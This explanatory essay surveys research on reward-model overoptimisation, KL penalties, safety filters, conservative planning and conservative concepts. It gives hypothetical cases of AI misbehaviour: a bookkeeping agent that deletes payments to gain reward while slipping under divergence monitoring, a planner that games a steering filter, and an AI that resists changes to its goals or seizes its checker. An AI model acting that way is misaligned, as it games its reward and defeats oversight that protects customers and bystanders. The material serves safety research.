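*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how the quality of answers changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers used labels from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

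The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score continued to rise. For reinforcement learning, a good fit was

R = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula peaks when ln d = a/b − 1, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 7.4 nats if a/b is 2 and 20 nats if a/b is 2.5. A moderately better reward model can therefore allow nearly three times the divergence, so no single KL value is safe for every system.

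The optimisation method matters too. Best-of-n sampling reached a given score with much less divergence than reinforcement learning and began to overoptimise at a lower divergence. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers produces only about 10 nats of divergence. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

In their experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. At any divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as one trained without it, so they set the penalty's weight to zero in most runs. They warned that this result could depend strongly on other training settings.

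*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyzes theoretically how large the KL budget should be for a given number of human comparisons, since more comparisons make the reward model more accurate. In the original experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance.

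### Extreme errors at almost no cost

Even a very small KL budget can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

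The policy in the proof behaves mostly like the reference policy, except that it raises the probability of rewards above some threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. These rewards are larger than t, so they add roughly c or more to the average reward. As t grows, the policy obtains larger rewards less often, and its distance from the reference policy depends on how rare those rewards were under the reference policy.

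The table shows two cases with c = 10, so the average reward rises by about 10 or more. The probability that the reference's reward exceeds t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

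If rewards under the trusted policy have a heavy tail, a new policy can stay close to it and still raise its average reward substantially by seeking very large rewards on rare occasions. This doesn't work with a light tail, because larger rewards are so much rarer that seeking them less often doesn't keep the new policy close.

If the true usefulness of the answers has a light tail, it can't improve much when the divergence is close to zero. All the extra reward then comes from errors in the reward model, and the answers are on average no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They also prove that if usefulness and error are independent and both have light tails, and usefulness has no upper limit, the best policy can be made as useful as one likes by lowering β enough.

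In tests of two open reward models on random text and on answers from a chat model, most of the rewards looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A targeted search for text with an extreme reward raised the reward only from 0.33 to 2.24, and the text it found was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A policy that produced that text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and an average reward about 0.02 higher.

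This makes catastrophic Goodhart less likely for those models, but the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text. Kwa and colleagues also note that other policies earn high rewards too, so training may not find the ones in their proof. Developers can rule out the effect by limiting the reward, but this causes other problems where extreme results matter. A trading system with limited rewards, for example, would be penalized no more for a huge loss than for a large one.

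The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Suppose a reward model is accurate for very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors on average ones. Even if it is unbiased at every level of quality, the highest scores will mostly go to average answers that it overrates, because the errors can raise their scores above those of very good answers. Kwa and colleagues give a mathematical example in which usefulness falls back to its average under strong selection, even though the errors have light tails. They think a dependence of this kind explains why the gold score fell in the earlier experiments.

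### When the reference only imitates the trusted policy

So far, the reference and the trusted policy have been the same. In practice, designers may trust a group of people, but the reference may be a model that imitates them. Cohen and colleagues show that this substitution can remove the protection.

Suppose the trusted people never disable an alarm, but their imitator does so with probability 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so training puts almost no pressure on the imitator to change. A new policy that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. The KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the two small divergences don't limit how far the new policy can diverge from the people.

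The problem is worst in new situations. A careful imitator can't be sure what people would do in situations they have never faced, so it has to give some probability to many kinds of behaviour. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that considers every possible program as an explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One program predicts that people will behave normally until some new event occurs and then do whatever maximises the system's reward. No past observation contradicts this program, because the event has never happened.

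If this addition makes a program 20 bits longer, the imitator must give the longer version at least 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) of the original's weight. The system can then switch to maximising its reward after the event while adding at most about 13.9 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator. The real addition would probably be longer, but this limit doesn't grow with how long the system runs. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after developers have collected enormous datasets.

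Another experiment used Mixtral, a language model from 2023. One copy played a student, and a trained agent played a teacher, rewarded for the positive tone of the student's replies. The agent could diverge from the original Mixtral model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student also replied with silence. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, so a long series of silences earned a high total reward. The agent used most of its budget at the start, because once the conversation had become silent, the reference model also assigned high probability to silence. In longer conversations with the same budget, empty replies were at least as frequent as in shorter ones. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original model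 above the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that occurs about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. They infer that the agent was further from real human behaviour than its measured divergence suggested. The experiment supports only part of the theory, since the ideal imitator can't be built and Mixtral is a much weaker predictor. Silence is also a minor harm, and the experiment doesn't show that a system would find a dangerous strategy with as little divergence.

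As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It uses several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. If three models give an act probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero, and any finite limit on divergence from the imitator prevents the new policy from performing the act. When the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, the system asks for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. If the true model of the people is among those considered, a limit on divergence from this imitator also limits divergence from the people. The full calculation is impossible, and nobody yet has a practical approximation that Cohen and colleagues would trust where a catastrophe is possible.

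### Comparing the states a policy visits

Small differences in action can also add up to large differences in outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a simulated system that gives insulin to people with diabetes, with a reward that puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy in each situation, so its action probabilities stayed close to the reference's. But the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range, which rarely happened under the reference policy.

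Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with less weight on later steps. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) = E[ μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 ]

Here μ is the new policy's occupancy measure, μ₀ is the reference policy's, and the average is over the new policy's states and actions. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it penalises very large ratios much less. The table shows both for an action with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy.

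| New probability of the act | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 6.2 | 250,000 |
| Always | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

The chi-squared divergence also detects the policy's change in the heavy-tailed example. When the policy raises the probability of a reward above 1,000 to 1%, the KL divergence is 0.15 but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

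This divergence comes with a guarantee. Suppose the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and that the new policy never does anything with a reference probability of zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Both gains are improvements over the reference, measured in standard deviations of the reference's rewards. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to provide such a guarantee in general.

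The table compares the penalties in five settings by the median true reward of five training runs, where higher is better. The last column uses visited states and actions, except for the chatbot, where comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing answers.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
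| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For each method, the researchers reported the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the weight another way, although the chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of weights.

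The occupancy method again relies on a learned component. Nobody can compute how often two policies visit every state in a large world, so Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to tell which policy a state came from, and estimate the ratio of visit frequencies from its output. If the network's output doesn't reflect differences in glucose level, the penalty won't either. And if the reference policy only imitates the trusted people, the ratio is still based on the imitator's probabilities rather than theirs.

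### The case for the KL penalty

The same table contains some of the best evidence for the ordinary KL penalty. Without a penalty, the chatbot's true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the KL penalty, it rose to 16.81, close to the result for chi-squared. In the glucose task, the KL penalty did not improve on the reference, but it prevented nearly all the damage that unrestricted training caused. The penalty is also easy to compute for language models, which already produce the probabilities it needs.

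The penalty works best when an episode is a single answer, because there are no later steps in which a small change can grow. It also works better when the reward model's errors are moderate and harmful behaviour is extremely rare under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues expected that once developers trained language models to use tools or hold long conversations, policies with similar action probabilities would no longer reliably have similar occupancy.

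A low divergence may also preserve what a model has already learned. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on example answers. When both methods performed similarly on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. They found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, determined how much the model forgot. They also found that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with a low divergence.

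*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker link between forgetting and divergence. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was 0.52, so a linear fit leaves about 73% of the variation unexplained. In some comparisons, a larger divergence did not lead to more forgetting. Divergence is a useful warning sign for lost abilities, but developers still have to test the abilities they care about.

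### Behaviour can change while scores stay flat

The choice of test also matters. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for comparing a model before and after a modification. Both versions answer the same prompts, which are grouped by subject. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from each group and describes a difference between the versions. Another model then uses the description to guess which version wrote each of several new answers. The method keeps a description only if the guesses pass a statistical test that corrects for the number of descriptions tested.

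Pope and colleagues applied this to three modifications: training a model on another model's reasoning, editing ten facts stored in a model, and trying to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs. The prompts came from collections about personality and values (Persona), descriptions of people and groups (BOLD) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

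| Modification | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ten edits should have changed only ten facts. The model's scores barely changed on the usual Persona benchmark, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. But in longer answers, the edited model often drifted to the subject of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, which suggests that this edit affected answers on unrelated subjects.

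These experiments show how little a narrow comparison can reveal, although they did not use a KL penalty. The Yes-or-No scores covered 135 kinds of behaviour but missed the change because they were based on a single word. The choice of prompts matters too. For the third modification, a developer who had used only the Persona prompts would have found no side effects, while the BOLD prompts revealed a mild increase in blanks and factual errors.

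The method compares typical answers, and Pope and colleagues warn that it may miss rare failures. An average KL divergence has the same weakness. If a policy changes completely on one prompt in 1,000, and the divergence on that prompt is 14 nats, the average over all prompts rises by only 0.014 nats.

### A small divergence and an expensive act

Suppose a company trains an agent to reconcile its customers' accounts and rewards it when the accounts balance. The reference policy is a model that imitates experienced bookkeepers. The penalty weight β is 0.1, and the company allows a divergence of 20 nats per episode from the reference.

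Sometimes a payment has no matching invoice. The bookkeepers ask the customer about it, but the agent could make the accounts balance at once by deleting the payment. The bookkeepers have never done this, but their imitator still assigns it a probability of one in a million per episode.

Deleting the payment earns 0.92 more reward than asking about it. Under the formula for the best policy, this difference makes deletion about 10,000 times more likely, so the agent deletes payments in roughly 1% of episodes. This adds only 0.08 nats to the agent's divergence from the trusted policy. The agent has also learned a new layout for its reports, which adds 6 nats, so the company's monitoring shows a total of about 6.1 nats.

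Before release, the company checks 50 sets of accounts by hand and has a 61% chance of seeing no deletion. The agent then handles 10,000 sets a month and deletes payments from about 100 of them. The accounts balance, so customers have no immediate reason to complain.

Doubling β would have reduced the deletions to about one in 10,000 episodes. But the reported divergence is 6.1 nats, below the limit of 20, so the company is more likely to relax the penalty than to tighten it.

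## What does "nearest acceptable action" mean?

The bookkeeping agent stayed within its limit on KL divergence because the limit covers its behaviour as a whole, and it rarely deleted payments. A *safety filter* checks each action separately, so it can block a deletion however rare deletions are. Many filters replace a blocked action with the acceptable action closest to it.

### The projection formula

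Let a₀ be the action that the system proposes in state s, and let A(s) be the set of acceptable actions in that state. The filter returns

a* = the action a in A(s) that minimises d(a, a₀)

where d is a distance. An acceptable proposal is at distance zero from itself, so it passes unchanged.

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal and colleagues placed such a filter, which they called a *safety layer*, after the network that chooses the actions. Suppose a platform must not tilt by more than C degrees. A second trained network estimates g, a list that gives the tilt each motor adds per unit of speed. If the current tilt is c, the constraint is c + g·a ≤ C. With one constraint and straight-line distance, the closest acceptable action is

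a* = a₀ − λg, where λ = max( 0, (c + g·a₀ − C) / ‖g‖² )

Let c be 0.8, C be 1 and g be (0.4, 0.3). Running both motors at speed 1 would tilt the platform to 1.5 degrees. λ is 0.5/0.25, or 2, so the filter subtracts 0.8 from the first speed and 0.6 from the second. The motors then run at 0.2 and 0.4, and the predicted tilt is exactly 1 degree. But if the second motor really adds 0.9 degrees per unit of speed instead of 0.3, the platform tilts to 1.24 degrees.

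The choice of distance affects which action is selected even when g is correct. Suppose the designers record the second motor's speed in a unit ten times smaller, which makes its numbers ten times larger. Under the same formula, the first motor then runs slowly backwards and the second runs at 99% of its proposed speed. The predicted tilt is still 1 degree, but a different action is now the closest.

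*Control-barrier filters* look further ahead. They use a function B that is positive in states from which the system can stay safe. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give the usual form:

minimise ‖a − a₀‖ subject to B(f(s, a)) ≥ α · B(s)

Here f predicts the next state, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9 and B is now 2, the next state must have a B of at least 1.8, so the system can approach the edge of the safe region only gradually. A smaller α lets it approach faster. If B and f are correct and every safe state has an action that satisfies the constraint, the system never has to leave the safe region.

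### A steering angle of 0.30

A car's planner proposes steering left by 0.30 radians (about 17 degrees) to avoid a pothole. A trained classifier rejects the proposal because the car would hit a bollard on the centre line. The classifier accepts angles up to 0.10, which take one wheel through the pothole. It also accepts angles of 0.45 or more, which take the car around the bollard through the oncoming lane.

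Suppose the car's world model predicts that at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45 the car would be 0.7, 2.0 and 2.9 metres to the left when it reaches the bollard, and would spend 0, 0.5 and 3 seconds in the oncoming lane. Suppose also that an encoder turns each outcome into two numbers: the position in metres, and the seconds in the oncoming lane multiplied by a weight k.

| What the filter compares | Distance from 0.30 to 0.10 | Distance from 0.30 to 0.45 | Angle it returns |
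|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angles | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Predicted positions | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Predicted times in the oncoming lane | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| Internal vectors, k = 0.3 | 1.31 | 1.17 | 0.45 |
| Internal vectors, k = 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.54 | 0.10 |

The answer changes at a k of about 0.38. In a real encoder, training sets such weights, and the designers may never see them.

Comparing predicted outcomes can also give an odd result. The predicted outcome of 0.30 is a collision, and the acceptable outcome most similar to a collision may be a near miss. The designers would rather preserve the proposal's purpose, which was to avoid the pothole, but none of these distances represents that purpose.

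The boundary of the acceptable set and the distance used to choose within it can fail independently. If the boundary is exact and the other lane is empty, a poor distance subjects the passengers to an unnecessary swerve, but it can't cause a harm that the boundary rules out. If the boundary is wrong and a cyclist is approaching in the other lane, the distance determines whether the error matters. A filter that compares actions by time spent in the oncoming lane returns 0.10 and never uses the part of the acceptable set that is wrong.

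The projection also tends to land where the classifier is least reliable, because the closest acceptable action to a rejected one normally lies on the edge of the acceptable set. If the true limit is 0.47 instead of 0.45, the classifier is wrong on 3% of test angles spread evenly from 0 to 0.60. But when the filter compares steering angles, it returns 0.45 for every proposal between 0.275 and 0.45, and each of these corrections is unsafe. Designers can add a safety margin, as Nakamura and colleagues do, which helps if the margin is larger than the error.

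### Filters inside a world model

Nobody can write a formula for B when the hazard is a bag of sweets spilling on a table. *Latent safety filters* learn it from pictures. They work on the internal vectors of a world model, which engineers call *latents*. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced a version in which a classifier gives each vector z a margin ℓ(z), negative if the vector represents a failure. The filter then learns a safety value:

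V(z) = min( ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any action can reach )

where z′ is the predicted next vector. V is the worst margin that lies ahead if the system acts as safely as it can from now on. If the safest possible braking leads through margins of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, V is −0.1. The car is going to crash even though its present position looks fine.

Most latent filters either let the proposal through or switch to a separately trained fallback policy, rather than search for the nearest acceptable action. Nakamura and colleagues compared switching and searching using a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets. To find the nearest acceptable action, the filter sampled thousands of actions, discarded those that broke the learned constraint and returned the remaining one most similar to the proposal. The table shows the results of 60 trials per method.

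| Method | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Nearest action, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Nearest action, smoothed margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Choosing the nearest action helped only with a smoothed margin. An ordinary classifier saturates, so its output jumps from one extreme to the other at the boundary, and the filter can't use it to compare the safety of two accepted actions until one is close to the boundary. The smoothed margin changes gradually between safe and failed examples.

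The training data also mattered. In a separate test, Nakamura and colleagues trained the safety value only on the fallback policy's cautious movements. The filter then had to evaluate task movements that were rare in that data, and the robot spilled the sweets in 20% of trials.

The same researchers also measured the average size of corrections in a simulated driving task, with 100 drives per filter. The nearest-action filter without smoothing made corrections averaging 1.3 and had collisions in 3 drives. A switching filter with smoothing made larger corrections, averaging 2.0, and had no collisions. Three collisions are too few to rank the filters, but smaller corrections didn't guarantee safer drives.

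### Unfamiliar situations

A latent filter evaluates an action by its predicted future, so an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out. For example, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives that never entered a forbidden area. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the imagined car jumped to a safe place elsewhere.

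The proposed remedy treats a predicted step as dangerous if several trained predictors disagree about it. The test used a simulated robot that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. Without a filter, the robot succeeded safely in 58% of attempts and failed in 41%. With an ordinary latent filter, it succeeded safely in 68% and failed in 30%. With the new filter, it succeeded safely in 72%, ran out of time in 8%, and failed in 20%, which is about half the failure rate without a filter.

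Predictors can also agree on a wrong answer. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a simulated car that traveled 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it had in training. The predictors' disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Another filter adjusts its threshold when its safety estimates are inconsistent. Those estimates stayed consistent for several steps after the car entered the zone because the filter had learned all of them from the same faulty world model.

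Cao and Bansal instead compare the vector that the model predicted with the vector that the encoder computes from the next observation. The larger this distance has been, the wider the filter searches around its next prediction for the worst safety value. On a real robot arm with delayed camera images, the new method rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of three earlier filters. The method can respond to errors only after observing them, and it has no formal safety guarantee. It also relies on a learned distance, which will stay small if the encoder drops the feature that the model predicted wrongly.

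### A hazard that the encoder drops

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests what happens when an encoder leaves out a hazard. A simulated ball rolls through a maze where one block moves between episodes. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. A filter checks each push and brakes the ball if it classifies the push as dangerous.

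The three filters used different encoders. The first encoder came from a world model trained without safety labels, the second came from a world model also trained to predict the labels, and the third was a separate encoder trained only on the labels. Each filter was calibrated to miss 2% of hazards by scoring 598 known hazards and setting the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score.

| Encoder | All hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe pushes refused | Reachable goals reached |
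|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model with labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The filter on the ordinary world model met its overall target but missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, so a developer who checked only the overall rate would not have noticed the problem. The calibration also assumes that hazards encountered in use resemble those in the recordings, which contained random pushes. Mootz and colleagues leave planner-chosen pushes to future work.

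They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was dangerous in one and safe in the other. In the ordinary world model's vectors, the two scenes in a pair were typically about 0.00001 times as far apart as dangerous scenes from different pairs. Its filter always treated both scenes in a pair the same way, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. No distance computed from those vectors could reliably have distinguished a blocked path from a clear one.

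The separate encoder fixed most of this, though the evidence comes from only one environment and one world model. The encoder can't help with hazards the camera doesn't show. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) likewise found that control policies can become unsafe when the internal vector lacks the variables needed to recognise a hazard.

Features that are good for drawing the boundary may be bad for choosing an action. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets users define a failure with a picture. Its filter rejects any state whose vector has a high cosine similarity to the picture's. With the world model's original vectors, the filter misjudged 48% of unsafe states as safe. A small network trained on the true positions of a simulated car reduced this to 8%. But when the whole filter used only that network's output, its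 fallback policy kept the car safe in 50% of drives, compared with 92% when the filter also had the original vectors. The network had kept the car's position but discarded its heading, which is needed for driving.

### Conservative planning

A filter that returns the closest acceptable action measures distance from the proposal it just rejected, while *conservative planning* measures distance from plans that people have already approved. In an example from Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an AI that has to make a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building tiny machines to assemble one, because people usually make burritos by cooking. If people in a video game carry boxes along the ground, an AI that could fly would still carry its box that way.

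Sometimes an unusual plan is better, perhaps because it has fewer side effects. The AI can then mark the unusual step and ask a person before carrying it out. This avoids a flaw in automatic replacement, where a filter that must return something will return the nearest option even if every option is bad.

Flagging needs a good measure of what counts as unusual. If the measure wrongly flags 2% of ordinary steps, about 55% of ordinary 40-step plans will contain at least one false flag, and the people who check them may start approving flags without reading them. Ordinary steps can also add up to an unusual plan. A robot that lends out the spare key, sends the caretaker home and locks the building has taken three familiar steps that together shut everyone out.

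Familiar plans aren't always good either. Arbital considers an AI that has to make people smile. A conservative planner might give people heroin, which already exists, instead of inventing a new drug. The article also warns that even a narrow set of familiar plans may include dangerous ones, and that a strong search will look for them if they score well. It suggests treating a plan as unusual if it is the only familiar plan with some property that the search rewards, but notes that every planned event is unusual in one way, because the AI planned it.

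### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's term *nearest unblocked strategy* describes what often happens when designers forbid bad plans one at a time. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI has the goal of making people happy. As its abilities grow, it discovers it could do this by giving them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. The AI next considers cocaine. After the programmers ban every listed drug, it plans to invent a new one. When they forbid it to give anyone drugs by force, it plans to build a separate machine that does so, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin.

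The next plan resembles the forbidden one because both have the property the goal rewards. Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 98 and telling jokes 5. A penalty of 100 on heroin lowers its score to zero, so the AI chooses cocaine. The programmers wanted it to tell jokes, but to get that result they would have to penalize everything that scores above 5 for the wrong reason.

A safety filter has a similar weakness, and a projection can make it worse. If driving through the oncoming lane saves time, a planner trained with the steering filter in place may learn to propose 0.30 because the filter changes that to 0.45. The filter counts every such proposal as a rejection, but the planner still gets the route that scores best.

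Arbital lists the argument's preconditions. The system must search for whatever satisfies its goal, and it must have so many options that designers can't describe all the bad ones. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre has no loopholes, because anyone can check all nine squares. The designers must also be unable to state exactly what they value; otherwise they could put that into the goal instead of adding prohibitions.

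Limiting the search therefore weakens the effect, just as it can keep an imperfect distance harmless, but only until someone gives the planner more computing power. Human review can also help. In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers catch every harmful plan until the AI becomes able to resist changes to its goals. He accepts that the story could end well if the AI kept asking about new kinds of plans and didn't deceive anyone, but he advises against depending on this. Reviewers will also probably find it harder to judge a plan that only just satisfies a rule they wrote.

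In the comments below the article, a commenter called Paul objects that sensible developers won't build a system that maximises a goal subject to a list of exceptions, because that design is hopeless for many other reasons. He sees the problem as an argument against such designs rather than an obstacle for every design. Yudkowsky replies that other designs, including agents that seek human approval, will probably also end up searching a large space for the highest score. If he is right, the problem returns wherever the designers' description of approval has gaps. Both agree that adding prohibitions one by one won't make a powerful optimiser safe.

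### A small correction in the log

Suppose the designers of the steering filter trained its classifier on quiet roads, where drivers passed bollards on either side without meeting anyone. The planner then proposes a steering angle of 0.30 while a cyclist is approaching in the other lane. The filter compares only steering angles, so it returns 0.45, the nearest angle its classifier accepts, and the cyclist swerves into a ditch to avoid the car.

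The car has hit nothing, so its log shows a correction of 0.15 and no collision. Steering at 0.10 would have taken one wheel through the pothole, and the log would have shown a larger correction of 0.20. If the company compares versions of the filter by their average correction size, it will prefer the version that drives into the oncoming lane. An engineer who looks up this entry will find that the original proposal would have hit a bollard, and may count the correction as a success for the filter.

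## How does similarity decide what counts as an instance of a concept?

The steering filter accepted an angle that endangered a cyclist because its classifier had learned only from roads without cyclists. Its rule fit the training examples but was too broad. A conservative concept is meant to avoid this by covering little beyond the approved examples, so it needs a measure of how close a new case is to them.

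### Four numbers and a burrito

Arbital introduces the idea with a guessing game. A teacher has a concept in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also admits 9⁹⁹⁹, which has little in common with 19 except being odd. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits too and admits only nine numbers. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and admits seven. A list of the four examples admits the fewest, but it isn't a simple rule and can't admit anything new.

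In the burrito problem, an AI has to make a burrito that people can safely eat, after seeing five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups won't exclude poison unless one of the other objects was poisoned. The designers could add a burrito that contains botulinum toxin and label it as wrong, but the AI might still accept one with ricin, and after a ricin example it might accept one with radioactive iodine. A conservative concept, which stays close to the approved examples, could make it unnecessary to list poisons. None of the five original burritos contained poison, so the concept should exclude every poison, including those that nobody thought of.

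The concept also has to cover burritos rather than pictures of burritos, since a poisoned one and a safe one can look identical.

### Close by which measure?

The rule "from 3 to 19" stays near its examples only if distance is measured on the number line. Suppose instead an encoder keeps only the last digit of each number. The table compares five rules that all fit the teacher's answers.

| Rule | Numbers from 1 to 100 it admits | Last digits it covers |
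|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 5 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 5 |
| Numbers ending in 3, 5 or 9 | 30 | 3 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 3 |

The rule "ending in 3, 5 or 9" is broad if similarity means closeness on the number line, because it covers numbers that are far apart. If an encoder compares numbers by their last digits, the rule is as narrow as a list of the examples themselves, and much simpler. A conservative learner using that encoder would choose the rule and accept 1,000,003 as an instance of the concept.

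Probability gives a reason to prefer narrow rules. If the teacher picks each example at random from a concept with n members, the chance of getting these four in this order is 1/n⁴. There are seven primes from 3 to 19 and nine odd numbers, so the examples are (9/7)⁴, or about 2.7, times as likely if the concept is the primes. A learner can weigh that advantage against the extra complexity of the prime rule. But nobody can count the possible burritos, so to say that one set of burritos is smaller than another, the designers have to decide which differences between burritos matter, and how much.

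### Is this only a cautious classifier?

In the comments below the article, a reader called Eric asks whether a conservative concept is simply a classifier that avoids false positives while remaining simple. Another commenter turns this into a formula for training to minimise:

100 · (1 − λ) · (false-positive rate) + (1 − λ) · (false-negative rate) + λ · (complexity)

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much simplicity matters. A false positive, which is a bad item that the classifier accepts, is weighted 100 times as heavily as a good item that it rejects.

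Yudkowsky replies that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so the description leaves out how to do it. The training examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about, and then the AI lacks the information to work out what they meant. For example, if no training example is poisoned, a rule that accepts poisoned burritos makes no mistakes on the training data, so the formula's heavier penalty never applies.

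The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) considers it hopeless to expect an AI to extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as its designers intend. In the alternative he describes, designers define a burrito as whatever a checking process they can actually run would approve, given enough time. The AI then has to predict the outcome of the check. Christiano argues that this removes the need for special work on conservatism. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" gets more reward by making only definite burritos, so ordinary training should make it cautious.

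Yudkowsky questions whether designers could build such a checker. The AI might seize control of the checker's output, or use a poison the designers had never heard of. Christiano answers that the checker may need to be only modestly more capable than the AI. If the designers check a random 1% of burritos, they can spend 50 times as much computation on each check as the AI spent on the burrito, and this increases total computation by only 50%. He thinks this is probably enough, but says the biggest open problem in his approach is finding a strategy that lets the checker win.

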